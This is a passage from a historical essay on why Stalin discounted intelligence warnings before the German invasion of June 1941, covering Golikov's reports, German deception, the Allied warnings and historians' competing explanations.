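Golikov concluded that Germany would most probably attack after it had defeated Britain or made peace with it. He also concluded that rumours and documents about war being inevitable that spring were disinformation from British, or perhaps even German, intelligence. He was therefore telling Stalin to distrust the reports he had just summarised, including the accurate one.

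Meltyukhov defends the report in part, arguing that its evidence was contradictory and that news of supposed talks between Germany and Britain seemed to support Golikov. This is a fair defence of Golikov's failure to choose the right plan, but it does less to excuse his advice on disinformation. He could have written that the reports conflicted and that troop movements over the next few weeks would help to settle the matter, but instead he gave his readers a reason to discount future warnings.

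Golikov kept to this view as the count rose. In early May he reported the increase from 70 to 107 divisions but forecast that Germany's next operations would be against the British, at Gibraltar and in North Africa and the Near East. Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, leaves open whether Golikov shared Stalin's opinion or pandered to it.

### The purges and Ivan Proskurov

Golikov had good reason to be careful. In June 1937 Stalin told a military council that Soviet military intelligence was weak and full of spies. The secret police then arrested and shot many intelligence officers, including the station chiefs in Germany, Britain and France. Five of Golikov's predecessors were shot, some before he took over and others afterwards.

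The purges damaged intelligence collection as well as honest reporting. Officers became afraid to serve abroad, because investigators had accused colleagues of treason years after a foreign posting. Any foreigner an officer recruited might later become evidence against him. Military Review suggests that the inexperienced replacements relied on rumours and observing shoulder straps because this was safer than recruiting agents in German headquarters. The explanation is plausible, though the article offers no direct testimony for it.

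Ivan Proskurov, a bomber pilot and Spanish Civil War veteran with no training in espionage, took over military intelligence in April 1939. His assistant Maria Polyakova remembered him as clever, capable and serious about learning the work. Kołakowski credits him with rebuilding the most important networks in Europe, but headquarters still lacked experienced analysts. At a conference in April 1940, Proskurov said there was a basement full of unprocessed material that would keep 15 people busy for a couple of years. He also complained that senior commanders did not look at much of what his officers produced.

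The conference reviewed the Soviet war against Finland, which had gone badly. Stalin blamed poor intelligence, and Proskurov refused to accept this. In June he warned that Germany would start preparing to invade the Soviet Union as soon as France fell. Stalin dismissed him on 27 July.

Proskurov's warning about Germany does not fully explain his death. Kołakowski attributes his dismissal to the failures of the Finnish war and a feud with Timoshenko, the defence commissar. Kołakowski dates his arrest to the spring of 1941, but other accounts say that Stalin ordered it in April and the police carried it out on 27 June, five days after the invasion. A firing squad shot him on 28 October with a group of other officers. Golikov therefore wrote his March report before Proskurov's arrest and execution, but he knew that his predecessor had contradicted Stalin and lost his post, and that several earlier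 chiefs were dead.

Golikov was as new to intelligence as Proskurov had been. Lavrenty Beria, the head of the NKVD, said Golikov was neither a soldier nor an intelligence officer, and Stalin called him inexperienced and naive. Golikov therefore had little standing to tell Stalin he had misread Hitler.

### Whether fear changed the figures

According to Murphy, Golikov later admitted that he had distorted intelligence because he was afraid of Stalin. The admission calls for some caution, since Stalin was dead by then and easy to blame. In the early 1960s, Golikov still insisted that his directorate's figures for German divisions had been reliable. Both statements can be true if fear affected his conclusions but not the figures.

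The counts suggest that Golikov's directorate reported what it believed. An official who wanted to reassure Stalin would have reported fewer German divisions than he believed were there, but the directorate consistently reported too many. It had also been overcounting before Golikov arrived, under the supposedly fearless Proskurov.

From July 1940 to June 1941 the directorate sent the Soviet leadership at least 95 messages about the German build-up, counting only those that Russia has declassified. General Vasily Tupikov, the military attaché in Berlin who had reported Hitler's order in December, wrote on 25 April that he expected a clash with Germany within the year. On 3 June Golikov asked the NKGB to recheck the German divisions and war plans, even though he had already made up his mind. Murphy, quoted in HistoryNet's review, observed that even Stalin's most sycophantic officials struggled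 to "choke off the constant flow of intelligence reporting."

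## German deception, foreign warnings and the expected ultimatum

Germany could not hide a build-up of this size in the east, so its planners concentrated on hiding its purpose and spread several explanations other than invasion. Foreign governments and at least one German diplomat tried to warn Moscow, but Stalin had some reason to distrust each of them.

### Other explanations for the troops

In the directive he signed in December 1940, reproduced in the *Analytical List of Documents*, Hitler told his commanders that keeping the intention to attack secret was of decisive importance. He expected to order the concentration of troops about eight weeks before the invasion, so people living beside Polish railway lines would see the troop trains for at least two months.

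Germany's main cover story was that it was only pretending to threaten the Soviet Union, so that the British would lower their guard. According to a German record from early 1941, which prosecutors read out at Nuremberg in December 1945 and the history website PHDN (1945) reproduces, the army would concentrate troops in the east "as a feint for Sea Lion", the plan to invade Britain, and for Marita, the invasion of Greece. The story also offered an explanation for leaks, because any evidence of war preparations that a Soviet agent found in Poland could be part of the decoy. In February the German High Command added mock preparations for landings in Britain from France and Norway.

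Other officials described the troops as defensive. On 23 April General Alfred Jodl of the High Command told the German Foreign Office that Germany had brought up more units because Soviet forces across the border had grown stronger. In early May the High Command told its military attaché in Moscow that the only troops on the border were rear cover for the campaign in the Balkans, and that the rumours of war looked like a British attempt to "poison the wells". It suggested he mention German troop trains then running from east to west, a detail that would have been misleading even if true.

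Hitler also withheld his plans from his own embassy in Moscow. In a letter to the Italian leader Mussolini on 21 June, printed in the *Analytical List of Documents*, he wrote that he would wait until the last moment to inform his ambassador there. He asked Mussolini to tell the Italian ambassador in Moscow nothing, in case the Soviets could read coded reports. German diplomats in Moscow who denied the rumours could therefore do so fairly honestly.

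A third explanation was that Germany was putting pressure on Moscow. Ernst von Weizsäcker, the senior official in the German Foreign Office, noted on 17 May that he had told the Swedish minister that developments between Germany and the Soviet Union depended on Stalin's conduct. Anyone who heard this would conclude that Stalin could still prevent a war by giving Germany what it wanted.

### Whaley's thesis

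In *Codeword BARBAROSSA*, Barton Whaley attributed the surprise mainly to German deception. A review in *Book Reviews* contrasts his argument with two older ones, which blamed incompetent Soviet intelligence or Stalin's refusal to heed warnings. Whaley argued that the Germans exploited Stalin's expectation that they would issue an ultimatum before attacking. He called this the "ultimatum stratagem". A leader who expects an ultimatum also expects some notice before an attack and a chance to avert it through concessions.

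Daniel, Herbig and colleagues (1980), in *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception*, use Barbarossa to distinguish two kinds of deception. One increases ambiguity, as when the Allies threatened so many coasts before the Normandy landings of 1944, from Scandinavia to the eastern Mediterranean, that Germany kept troops in Norway and the Balkans that it needed in France. The other misleads by making a single wrong answer so attractive that the victim relies on it completely. Daniel and colleagues consider Barbarossa an unusually strong example of the second kind, and quote Whaley's verdict that the stratagem left Stalin "quite certain, very decisive, and wrong."

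Wohlstetter described a different problem at Pearl Harbor, where analysts had trouble telling relevant reports from irrelevant ones. One more good report can help with that problem, but a leader who is sure of the wrong answer will probably interpret the report to fit it. In the same volume, Richards Heuer argues that people keep favouring their first hypothesis even after being warned of possible deception.

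Expecting an ultimatum was also reasonable. Karl Schnurre, who negotiated Germany's trade with Moscow, wrote on 15 May that Germany could demand more than the January trade agreement promised. The Soviet Union had already delivered 632,000 tons of grain and 232,000 tons of petroleum that year, and the German ambassador told Hitler that Soviet officials had hinted at up to five million tons of grain the following year. Moscow seems to have been preparing for hard bargaining. A German consul in Manchuria obtained a Soviet circular, dated 9 May, that described negotiations with Germany as normal but called for warning Berlin that the Soviet Union would protect its interests.

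Weapons and Warfare points out that the expectation of an ultimatum helped the German deception in another way. Blackmail only works if the victim fears war, so reports that Germany was preparing for war fitted the theory that it was planning blackmail. Stalin could accept the reports of troops and aircraft and still expect an ultimatum from Hitler before any attack.

Whaley's verdict probably overstates how certain Stalin was and how clever the Germans were. Daniel and colleagues themselves write that the deception built on an expectation Stalin already had. Stalin was also calling up reservists that summer, which he had less reason to do if he was sure of peace. The cover stories did not fit together well, since an army cannot easily be both a decoy against Britain and a serious threat to Moscow, but none of them involved a sudden attack on the Soviet Union.

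### The letters attributed to Hitler

Murphy's book reprints two secret letters from Hitler to Stalin, which he found in published Russian sources. According to Steury, the letters were previously unknown in the West. Hitler confides that he is moving troops east to protect them from British bombing and to conceal his preparations for invading Britain, and he gives his word of honour as a head of state that Germany will not attack the Soviet Union.

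Steury expects some readers to doubt that the letters are genuine, but finds them hard to dismiss out of hand. Their contents cannot settle the matter, because the claim about invading Britain matches the documented cover plan, and a forger could have read about that plan. If they are genuine, Hitler lied to Stalin personally, which makes Stalin's confidence a little easier to understand. Other sources document the rest of the German deception well.

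### Churchill's message

By late March 1941, British codebreakers were reading German air force messages enciphered on the Enigma machine. They saw that Germany had ordered three of its five armoured divisions in Romania to southern Poland as soon as Yugoslavia seemed to have joined the German side. Germany cancelled the move when a coup in Belgrade overturned Yugoslavia's agreement with Germany. Churchill concluded that Hitler meant to invade the Soviet Union once the Balkans were secure.

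Churchill put these facts into a short message to Stalin on 3 April. Gilbert (2011), Churchill's official biographer, explains that Churchill attributed the information to a "trusted agent" to protect the secret of Enigma. The disguise was necessary, but it hid the best reason to believe the warning, which was that it came from intercepted German orders. An unnamed British agent might be mistaken or invented. Churchill also left Stalin to work out what the movements meant. A suspicious reader could conclude that there was nothing to worry about because Germany had cancelled the transfer.

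According to the catalogue of the Churchill Archives Centre (1941), Stafford Cripps, the British ambassador, was to deliver the telegram to Stalin personally. This was difficult because Soviet leaders avoided Cripps. He could not speak even to Molotov's deputy, Andrei Vyshinsky, until six days after Moscow signed a treaty with Yugoslavia on 5 April. Cripps passed the message to Vyshinsky, not Stalin, in the second half of April. The telegrams and minutes about it that Gorodetsky (1986) cites in *Churchill's Warning to Stalin* date from early April to 22 April.

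*Sovjets Nemesis*, the Swedish edition of a chapter from Churchill's war memoirs, lists an exasperating delay among its topics. Churchill's version should be read with some care, since Gorodetsky notes that he quoted a telegram from Cripps with "obvious omissions". The delay made the news about the tanks stale, but it probably made little difference because the invasion was still two months away. Stalin did not reply.

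Stalin had obvious reasons to distrust Churchill, who had been a leading advocate of military intervention against the Bolsheviks after the revolution. In the spring of 1941, Britain also badly needed an ally. In a telegram of 5 April, also in the Churchill Archives Centre, Churchill suggested that Stalin begin defensive preparations and look for allies. The advice was good, but Britain would have wanted Stalin to follow it even if Hitler had no plans to attack him. Even Weizsäcker argued to his own minister in April that a German attack on Russia would give the British new moral strength.

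British warnings became more detailed. Anthony Eden, the foreign secretary, gave Ivan Maisky, the Soviet ambassador in London, further Enigma material without revealing its source. Gilbert writes that on 10 June Maisky sent Moscow a list of the German units on the border. Moscow could compare the list with its own division counts.

### The American warning

Sumner Welles, the American under secretary of state, privately told the Soviet ambassador, Konstantin Umansky, that Washington believed Germany was planning to attack the Soviet Union. The date of this first warning is uncertain. In early July 1941, Welles recalled in *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Acting Secretary of State* that he had given it in January and predicted an attack in early summer. But on 20 March, Welles (1941) recorded in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State (Welles) Regarding A Conversation* that Umansky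 had asked about something Welles told him at their "last interview". If the two men had met in February or early March, the warning came later than January. On 20 March Welles also said that he had further information confirming the warning.

The United States was arming Britain, so Stalin could suspect Roosevelt of the same motive as Churchill. American diplomats also had doubts about what they heard. A State Department telegram from the spring reports a widespread rumour and adds that many who repeated it thought officials might have planted it, either to mystify Russia or as part of a war of nerves.

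A confident American warning could also be wrong. In the July conversation, Welles told Umansky that Japan had decided to break its neutrality pact with the Soviet Union and then declare war. He described these reports and those about Germany as "equally authentic." Japan never declared war on the Soviet Union. Stalin could not have known this in June, but the error shows why he would have been unwise to accept such a warning just because its sender was sincere.

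### Schulenburg's hints

Count Friedrich Werner von der Schulenburg, the German ambassador in Moscow, opposed a war with the Soviet Union. On 28 April he told Hitler that Stalin would never attack Germany and was ready to make further concessions. Hitler complained about Soviet troops and did not reveal that he had decided to invade. Schulenburg evidently suspected it. On 2 May he wrote to Berlin that he could hardly suppress rumours of war when every traveller from Germany brought more and could cite facts to support them.

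That month Schulenburg hinted in private conversations with Vladimir Dekanozov, the Soviet ambassador to Berlin, who was visiting Moscow, that relations were in danger and that the Soviet side should act. Steury calls the warning "nothing short of bizarre". Ambassadors do not normally warn a foreign government about their own, and Dekanozov could not tell whether Schulenburg was speaking for himself. If Hitler had sent him, a vague threat followed by an invitation to talk would have been a natural way to begin the blackmail Stalin expected. Schulenburg was probably trying to prevent a war, but his hints gave Stalin another reason to wait for German demands.

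### Rudolf Hess's flight

On 10 May Rudolf Hess, Hitler's deputy in the Nazi Party, flew alone to Scotland and parachuted out, hoping to arrange peace with Britain. The British locked him up, and Hitler disowned him.

Rudolf Hess's flight to Britain could both increase Stalin's fear of a German attack and reduce his trust in British warnings about it. Stalin and Golikov expected no attack until Germany had finished with Britain, so a senior Nazi looking for peace with the British should have made an attack seem more likely. But if London was secretly bargaining with Berlin, its warnings might be meant to frighten Stalin into mobilizing, which would give Hitler an excuse to attack. Nobody can measure how much each thought affected Stalin.

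### What ten warnings are worth

How much repeated warnings should change a leader's estimate depends heavily on where they come from. Suppose a leader thinks there is a 20 percent chance of an attack, or odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that a warning is three times as likely to arrive if an attack is coming as if it isn't. One warning triples the odds to 3 to 4, a probability of about 43 percent. Ten independent warnings triple the odds ten times, multiplying them by 59,049, and the chance of no attack falls below one in 10,000.

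If the leader believes that all ten warnings come from one deception, and that such a deception is three times as likely if an attack is coming, the ten warnings count as one and the probability is still 43 percent. If he believes the deceiver would be just as likely to send them with no attack coming, they are not evidence either way, and his estimate stays at 20 percent. Stalin could regard British warnings in roughly this second way, because Britain wanted him in the war whatever Hitler intended.

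If the ten warnings go back to three independent origins, the odds rise by a factor of 27 and the probability is about 87 percent. An intelligence service can therefore learn a lot by finding out who told whom.

Even a mild suspicion of deception can make a leader discount warnings that all agree. Suppose he puts the chance of an attack at 20 percent and sees a 10 percent chance that a deceiver controls all ten of his sources and will make every one warn of war regardless. Otherwise the sources are honest and independent, and each has a 60 percent chance of sending a warning before an attack and a 20 percent chance when none is coming. If all ten send warnings, his estimate of an attack rises only to 21 percent, but his belief in the deception jumps to about 99 percent. This is because ten honest sources would rarely all send warnings, even before an attack, while a deceiver can make sure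 that they do. No one controlled all of Stalin's sources, so the example is extreme, but it fits Steury's description of Stalin as a man who, once convinced of a conspiracy, treated each hint of an ulterior motive as further proof.

### Evidence that a deception could not explain away

This reasoning applies to what people told Stalin, but not to the German divisions that Soviet border troops could see for themselves. Neither Churchill nor anyone spreading rumours in Berlin could have faked those. German aircraft were also crossing the border. Moscow complained of 80 flights between 27 March and 18 April, and by 21 June it had counted another 180.

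The Germans were keeping outsiders away from their tanks, which made it less likely that the troops were a bluff, since a bluff works by letting the other side see a show of strength.

Germany also delayed or refused to take up Soviet concessions, which suggests that it was not planning an ultimatum to extract more of them. On 15 April the Soviet government gave in completely to a German demand about the northern end of the frontier, but Germany then stalled. According to an internal German note of 24 May, the aim was to put off a survey of the border by a joint commission. Schnurre also intended to delay the next round of trade talks unless Berlin gave him specific demands to present. On 13 June, according to a document listed by the Presidential Library, the trade commissar Anastas Mikoyan reported to Stalin that Germany had refused to send tankers to the Black Sea port of Batumi to collect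 oil.

Each of these facts had a possible innocent explanation, such as a shortage of ships or overworked officials, and Moscow did not know the motives behind the delays. But it could see that Germany was failing to collect concessions and oil already available to it, which was odd if Germany was massing an army to get more of both. Even if Hitler had been bluffing, it would not have been safe to ignore the German army, because he could change his mind faster than the Red Army could mobilize.

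### The TASS statement of 14 June

The Soviet government publicly answered the rumours through TASS, its news agency. Molotov gave Schulenburg the text of the statement on the night of 13 June, before the broadcast, so Berlin was clearly part of the intended audience. TASS blamed the rumours on forces that wanted the war to spread, and noted that the rumours had multiplied since Cripps returned to London.

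TASS's *None so Deaf as Will Not Hear* (1941), the version printed in *Pravda*, declared that Germany had made no demands on the Soviet Union and that no negotiations were under way. It said that Germany was faithfully observing the non-aggression pact and that rumours of an attack were baseless. TASS admitted that German troops had recently moved to eastern and north-eastern Germany, but said that the reasons, "one must suppose", had nothing to do with relations between the two countries. The text Molotov gave Schulenburg also said that the Red Army was calling up reservists only for training and to check the railways.

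If Stalin expected an ultimatum, the denial that Germany had made demands may have been an invitation for Hitler either to make some or to confirm that all was well. The denial also poorly reflected what Moscow knew. The Presidential Library lists two telegrams dated 13 June, one from Dekanozov in Berlin about German troops moving to the Soviet border and another from Maisky about Eden's information on the same build-up.

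On 15 June the German foreign minister, Ribbentrop, sent a secret message for the Hungarian prime minister. Ribbentrop wrote that Hitler would probably have to settle matters with Moscow by early July and would "make certain demands". The declaration he sent to Moscow six days later was full of accusations but contained no demands.

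## The refused alerts of June 1941 and the dispute over Stalin's reasons

While Stalin waited for German demands, Timoshenko, the defence commissar, and Zhukov, the chief of the General Staff, kept asking him to prepare the army for an attack. They wanted to put off war as much as he did, but unlike him they thought it was close. He refused most of their requests, and historians still disagree about why.

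### The plan of 15 May for a first strike

In mid-May the General Staff drafted a paper in the names of Timoshenko and Zhukov. It proposed that the Red Army mobilise secretly, under cover of training, and strike the German forces before they had finished assembling.

In *Roundtable XX-30* (Pons, Gorodetsky and colleagues, 2019), on Stephen Kotkin's biography of Stalin, the political scientist Cynthia Roberts quotes Stalin's reported answer from the book: "What, have you lost your mind? You want to provoke the Germans?" No known document shows that he approved the plan.

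The paper is good evidence that the generals took the German build-up seriously, though not that they expected war on any particular date. A general staff with a hostile army across the border ought to study a first strike. The Red Army could hardly have carried one out well. In its last war, it had taken 105 days to defeat Finland and suffered about 400,000 casualties.

### Refusals and half-measures

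The generals also made more modest requests. The Israeli political scientist Uri Bar-Joseph writes in *Response to Geoffrey Roberts, Stalin, Trump, and the Politics of Narcissism* (2018) that they began in May to demand the measures needed to meet an attack, and that Stalin refused nearly all of them until the day before the invasion. Zhukov wrote in his memoirs that if he had ignored Stalin's orders and deployed the army, he would have gone straight to "Beria's basement", the cells of the secret police.

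Memoirs need some caution here, because a general whose army collapsed has a motive to say he had asked for an alert. But the May paper and the draft order that Zhukov and Timoshenko took to the Kremlin on the evening before the invasion both support Zhukov's claim that he was worried.

Stalin directly helped the Germans by forbidding his forces to shoot down the German reconnaissance planes that kept crossing the border. David Murphy called this "probably the single greatest error" Stalin made in the year before the invasion. Moscow protested in writing instead. As late as 20 June, according to documents listed by the Presidential Library, the government was drafting a note demanding that the flights stop, and Molotov was telegraphing the text to his ambassador in Berlin.

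Murphy's verdict may be a little strong, since Germany already had plenty of photographs by the spring. But the ban let German crews keep their picture of the Soviet airfields up to date. It probably also taught Soviet pilots and gunners to hold their fire when they saw a German plane, which was a dangerous habit when Germany attacked on the morning of 22 June.

In *Stalin, Trump, and the Politics of Narcissism*, the historian Geoffrey Roberts (2018) disputes the claim that Stalin totally rejected his generals' demands, noting that he authorised many measures to strengthen the western military districts. Stalin called up reservists and let troops move west. According to Weapons and Warfare, at about two in the afternoon on 21 June he telephoned an order to bring Moscow's air defences to 75 percent readiness, hours before the frontier received its warning.

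Cynthia Roberts accepts that Stalin allowed these preparations, but thinks many of them were self-defeating and that they did little to change the odds or save lives. She and Geoffrey Roberts mostly describe the same record. Stalin let the army grow and move closer to the Germans but would not let it get ready to fight them, which left it in some ways worse off than a smaller army further back would have been.

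### The night of 21–22 June

The ambassadors' reports on the last day still disagreed. Ivan Maisky wrote from London that he considered a German attack unlikely. Vladimir Dekanozov, who had been cautious until then, reported from Berlin that invasion was imminent. Weapons and Warfare concludes that Stalin thought the Germans had fed Dekanozov disinformation.

That evening Timoshenko and Zhukov came to see Stalin and members of the Politburo, the Party's ruling committee. A German sergeant major had crossed the border a few hours earlier and told his interrogators that the attack would begin in the morning. The generals had brought a draft order for the troops nearest the frontier to man their positions. Stalin objected that the Germans might have sent the sergeant major to provoke this response, and replaced the draft with a weaker order.

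The weaker order became known as Directive No. 1. It warned that a surprise German attack was possible on 22 or 23 June in any of the five western military districts, from Leningrad to Odessa, and that it might begin with provocative actions. Troops were not to respond to provocations, but had to be fully ready for a sudden attack. They were to secretly occupy the firing points of the border fortifications during the night, and to disperse and camouflage their aircraft before dawn. Commanders could take no other measures without special orders.

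The directive was a real tactical warning and contained the right date, but it gave frontier commanders an almost impossible job. When the first shells landed, a commander would have to decide whether he was facing a provocation, which he must ignore, or an invasion, which he must defeat. He could lose his men if he mistook an invasion for a provocation, or be accused of starting a war if he made the opposite mistake.

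While the leaders talked, another German crossed the border. Alfred Liskow, a furniture maker and Communist serving in the 222nd Infantry Regiment, swam the river Bug near Sokal at about nine o'clock and told the Soviet border guards that the German army would attack at dawn.

Liskow was probably not the sergeant major whom Stalin heard about. Zhukov recalled that the commander of the Kiev district telephoned at around midnight to report a second deserter, a soldier of the 222nd Regiment who had swum the river and said the attack would start at four in the morning. If Zhukov remembered the time correctly, Liskow's warning arrived too late to affect the wording of the directive. Liskow had risked his life to bring it, but it left only about four hours to act. Soviet propagandists used his story for some months. The authorities arrested him in January 1942, and he disappeared in Siberia.

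The directive travelled slowly because district headquarters had to receive it from Moscow and then encipher it again for their armies. The Presidential Library's *June (starting June 22)* lists a telegram, dated the day of the invasion, in which the Western district passed the order to its 3rd, 4th and 10th Armies. The Baltic district sent its version at 2:25 a.m., according to a text on a personal website, *Execute not pardon Казнить нельзя помиловать*. That version still told troops not to fire at German planes over Soviet territory unless the planes attacked first.

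German guns opened fire at 3:15 German time, which was 4:15 in Moscow. The Baltic armies therefore had less than two hours to decipher the order, pass it down to their regiments, wake the men and get them into position. Even a commander who fully believed the directive could not have done all of this in that time.

According to a US Army history, *The World Will Hold Its Breath*, within several hours of sunrise the Germans had taken every bridge over the border rivers from the Baltic to the eastern end of the Carpathians and were capturing Soviet soldiers in their barracks. Their bombers hit cities as far apart as Murmansk and Sevastopol. German troops were well inside the Soviet Union before Moscow first ordered a counterattack.

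### Kuznetsov and the fleets

Admiral Nikolai Kuznetsov, the navy commissar, sent his warning faster. He had trained the fleets in a system of numbered readiness levels, so a short message was enough to bring ships and shore batteries to full alert. He gave the order by telephone and telegram late on the evening of 21 June. The Presidential Library lists his cipher telegram about a possible German attack, sent to the Baltic, Northern and Black Sea fleets and the Danube and Pinsk flotillas.

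The navy had an easier task than the army. Its ships lay in a handful of ports with permanent crews and good telephone lines, while the army had to reach well over a hundred divisions along a front of more than a thousand miles. The main German blow also fell on land, so the fleets' alert was never tested in the same way. Still, the comparison shows that one of Stalin's subordinates could act on the same warning within hours if he had prepared a simple signal. The army had no such signal and had to send a page of instructions that contained a contradiction.

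### Suvorov's claim of a planned Soviet attack

Vladimir Rezun, a Soviet military intelligence officer who defected to Britain, explained the surprise by arguing that Stalin was not trying to avoid war at all. In *Icebreaker*, written under the pen name Viktor Suvorov, he claimed that Stalin planned to attack Germany on 6 July 1941 and that Hitler struck first. In his view, the Red Army stood so close to the border because it was about to advance, and it defended itself badly because it had never planned to fight a defensive war. He also claimed that Soviet units had maps of Germany and German phrasebooks, but few maps of their own country.

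The idea predates Suvorov. Haslam (2000), in *Stalin and the German invasion of Russia 1941*, traces it to Field Marshal Wilhelm Keitel, the head of the German High Command. Haslam thinks it found a new audience among Germans who wanted to rehabilitate Hitler and Russians who wanted to be rid of the Soviet past. A few serious historians accept parts of it, including Mikhail Meltyukhov, who has thoroughly documented the errors of Soviet intelligence.

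Most historians reject the theory that Stalin was preparing to attack Germany and Hitler struck first. Hitler signed the Barbarossa directive five months before the Soviet General Staff wrote its plan of 15 May, so he cannot have been reacting to it, and Stalin seems to have turned the plan down. Soviet doctrine offers a simpler explanation for the position of the troops, since it called for answering an invasion with a counter-offensive into enemy territory. The CIA's *Review What Stalin Knew* agrees that this deployment made no sense for pure defence, but adds that few historians would call the badly equipped and purged Red Army ready for a grand offensive.

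Suvorov's timetable is also hard to reconcile with the state of the army. Forces due to attack in two weeks should have been close to combat readiness. A country preparing a secret attack also has more reason than usual to shoot down enemy planes photographing its troops, yet Stalin forbade his forces to fire on the German planes doing this.

### Gorodetsky's statesman and the fear of Britain

The historian Gabriel Gorodetsky, who wrote one of the main rebuttals of Suvorov, thinks Stalin behaved much as a tsar might have. In his 1999 book *Grand Delusion* he describes a rational, level-headed ruler who cared far more about the Balkans and access to the Black Sea than about world revolution. Stalin expected a peace conference by 1942. If he could stay out of the war until then, a weakened Britain would have to accept his gains in eastern Europe.

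Gorodetsky argues that Stalin saw Hitler as a mirror image of himself and so did not expect him to start a war on two fronts. Stalin also suspected Britain of trying to drag him into its war, and Geoffrey Roberts writes that the British did want to embroil him with Hitler. After Hess landed in Scotland, they spread rumours that Hess was seeking an alliance against the Soviet Union. The rumours made Stalin so distrustful of Britain that he did not believe its later warning of a real attack.

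Gorodetsky's best evidence, given in the roundtable by Pons and colleagues, is that until the end of May British intelligence also read the German deployment as pressure before negotiations. British analysts had nothing to fear from Stalin, and some of them were reading German signals, so their mistake suggests that a sensible person could honestly misjudge the build-up. But the British changed their minds about three weeks before the invasion, and Stalin did not, even though German troops were arriving on his border during those weeks.

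Haslam doubts that Stalin was a level-headed statesman. He argues that a rational ruler would not have destroyed so much of his own officer corps while Hitler was bidding for control of Europe. Nor would a rational ruler have lost contact with his agents in London throughout 1940, when Stalin's first priority was killing Leon Trotsky, a harmless exile in Mexico. Haslam thinks the atmosphere in the Kremlin resembled Spain under the Inquisition. The leaders' Marxist-Leninist distrust of all capitalist states shaped their view of the world, and their subordinates were too frightened to correct it. He also quotes Mikhail Kalinin, the Soviet president, who said just before the invasion that war was dangerous but was also a time "when it is possible to expand communism."

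Haslam's argument is a strong objection to calling Stalin level-headed in general, but it explains less about June 1941. A man who distrusted every capitalist state should have suspected Hitler at least as much as Churchill. Haslam still has to explain why Stalin considered Britain the more dangerous of the two, and Gorodetsky at least offers a few reasons.

### The quality of the intelligence

In Murphy's account, Stalin had excellent spies and ignored them. David Holloway, in *Stalin and Intelligence*, is more measured and allows that the reports were not all consistent. The shifting dates and planted stories support Holloway, but the inconsistencies were mostly about when and how Germany would attack, so they do much less to explain why Stalin doubted that it would attack that summer at all.

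Stalin was also wary of his services' findings on the American atomic bomb, which Holloway's chapter covers too, and in that case his judgment turned out to be right. Overruling one's spies is therefore not a mistake in itself. In a review of Murphy's book, quoted by Zenpundit, Donald Steury compares Stalin with Hitler, who was also a victim of his preconceptions in 1941. Although Stalin's intelligence services served him well and Hitler's did not, both men badly misjudged the coming war, so better reports alone would probably not have prevented either man's mistakes.

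### Explanations from personality

In their 2017 book *Intelligence Success and Failure*, Bar-Joseph and the political scientist Rose McDermott attribute the problem to Stalin himself. They point to his paranoia and his odd identification with Hitler, whom he was inclined to trust. They also say he had a high need for cognitive closure, meaning that he wanted a definite answer and disliked reopening a question once he had one.

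Bar-Joseph and McDermott test the idea by comparing Barbarossa with the battle for Moscow later that year. By October, Stalin was willing to accept intelligence that Japan would not attack Siberia, and he moved troops from the Far East to defend the capital. They infer that he had learned from what happened in June and restrained his worst habits.

Jervis, Dahl and colleagues (2018), in *Roundtable 10-15*, mostly admire the book but doubt this comparison. Erik Dahl objects that the evidence for learning is little more than that Stalin rejected warnings the first time and listened the second. Jeffrey Friedman points out that deciding an attack will not happen is different from deciding that one will. The conclusion that no attack was coming was also more welcome, since it gave Stalin soldiers he badly needed, so he may have been no more open-minded in October than in June.

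Geoffrey Roberts disputes the evidence that Stalin trusted Hitler. Bar-Joseph and McDermott quote Stalin as saying, after Hitler murdered his rivals in 1934, "Hitler, what a great man!" Their source is Valentin Berezhkov, a minor official who also claimed to have interpreted at a meeting with Roosevelt that he did not attend. Anastas Mikoyan, the trade commissar, reported a similar remark, but in his account Stalin admired how Hitler dealt with rivals, which is quite different from trusting him. Molotov dismissed the idea that Stalin trusted Hitler, saying, "He didn't trust his own people!"

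Roberts also doubts the need-for-closure explanation. Stalin got angry at unwelcome reports, as he did over the Berlin source in June, but he never stopped them from coming. This only partly answers Bar-Joseph and McDermott, because Stalin could have read every report and still refused to reconsider.

Personality also affects the people around a leader. The title *Conscious Action and Intelligence Failure* (Levy and Bar-Joseph, 2009) fits Filipp Golikov of military intelligence rather well. He made the distortions he later admitted deliberately, out of fear, and training in logic would not have prevented them.

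### Geoffrey Roberts's gamble and Bar-Joseph's reply

Roberts argued in 1993 that the disaster followed from a rational political calculation, in which Stalin assumed that Hitler would reason as he did and avoid a second front. Roberts has since put more weight on military overconfidence. The Soviet plan was to hold the Germans at the frontier and then launch huge counter-offensives. On this view, Stalin gambled on more months of peace because he expected the plan to work and thought he would lose little if he was wrong about the date.

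Unlike the others, this account explains why Stalin could read so many alarming reports and stay fairly calm. He had reportedly said that Hitler was not fool enough to mistake the Soviet Union for Poland or France. In February 1941 he boasted that the country could stay neutral because it had "a mighty army."

Bar-Joseph replied by asking what sort of person would believe that hundreds of previously reliable spies from Berlin to Tokyo had all become tools of the British. He also asked how a British plot could account for the millions of enemy soldiers deploying along the border, and why fear of British deception would lead anyone to spare German spy planes. The first question is partly unfair, since some of Stalin's honest agents did pass on planted stories. Stalin's expectation of an ultimatum is a better answer to the other two questions than the theory of a British plot. It would have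 made him anxious not to spoil the bargaining by shooting down a plane.

Bar-Joseph also asked why Zhukov and Timoshenko thought war was highly likely when Stalin did not, although all three had the same political interest in delaying it.

### Why the generals judged the danger differently

That last question is a good test for all the explanations. Inconsistent reports leave room for two opinions, but they don't explain why Stalin held the calmer one. Ideology doesn't explain the difference either, since Zhukov and Timoshenko were also Communists. Fear of Stalin should have pushed the generals toward his opinion, which makes their disagreement more impressive. Suvorov's theory does worst on this test because it denies that Stalin wanted to delay the war.

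Gorodetsky's account is more convincing if Stalin and the two soldiers were reading different things. Bar-Joseph himself says that the people around Stalin did not see all the relevant information. Stalin handled the British warnings, the Hess affair and the ambassadors' telegrams, while the soldiers probably spent more of their time on divisions and railways. The extra information may have made Stalin's judgment worse, because most of the misleading stories concerned German and British intentions, and someone who looked mainly at troop movements would have avoided much of the disinformation.

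Differences in personality easily explain why Stalin and Zhukov disagreed, perhaps too easily, because they could explain any disagreement between two people. The men's jobs also differed. A general's duty is to be ready, so he may ask for an alert even when he thinks war is only fairly likely. Zhukov's requests therefore do not prove that he thought war was much more likely than Stalin did.

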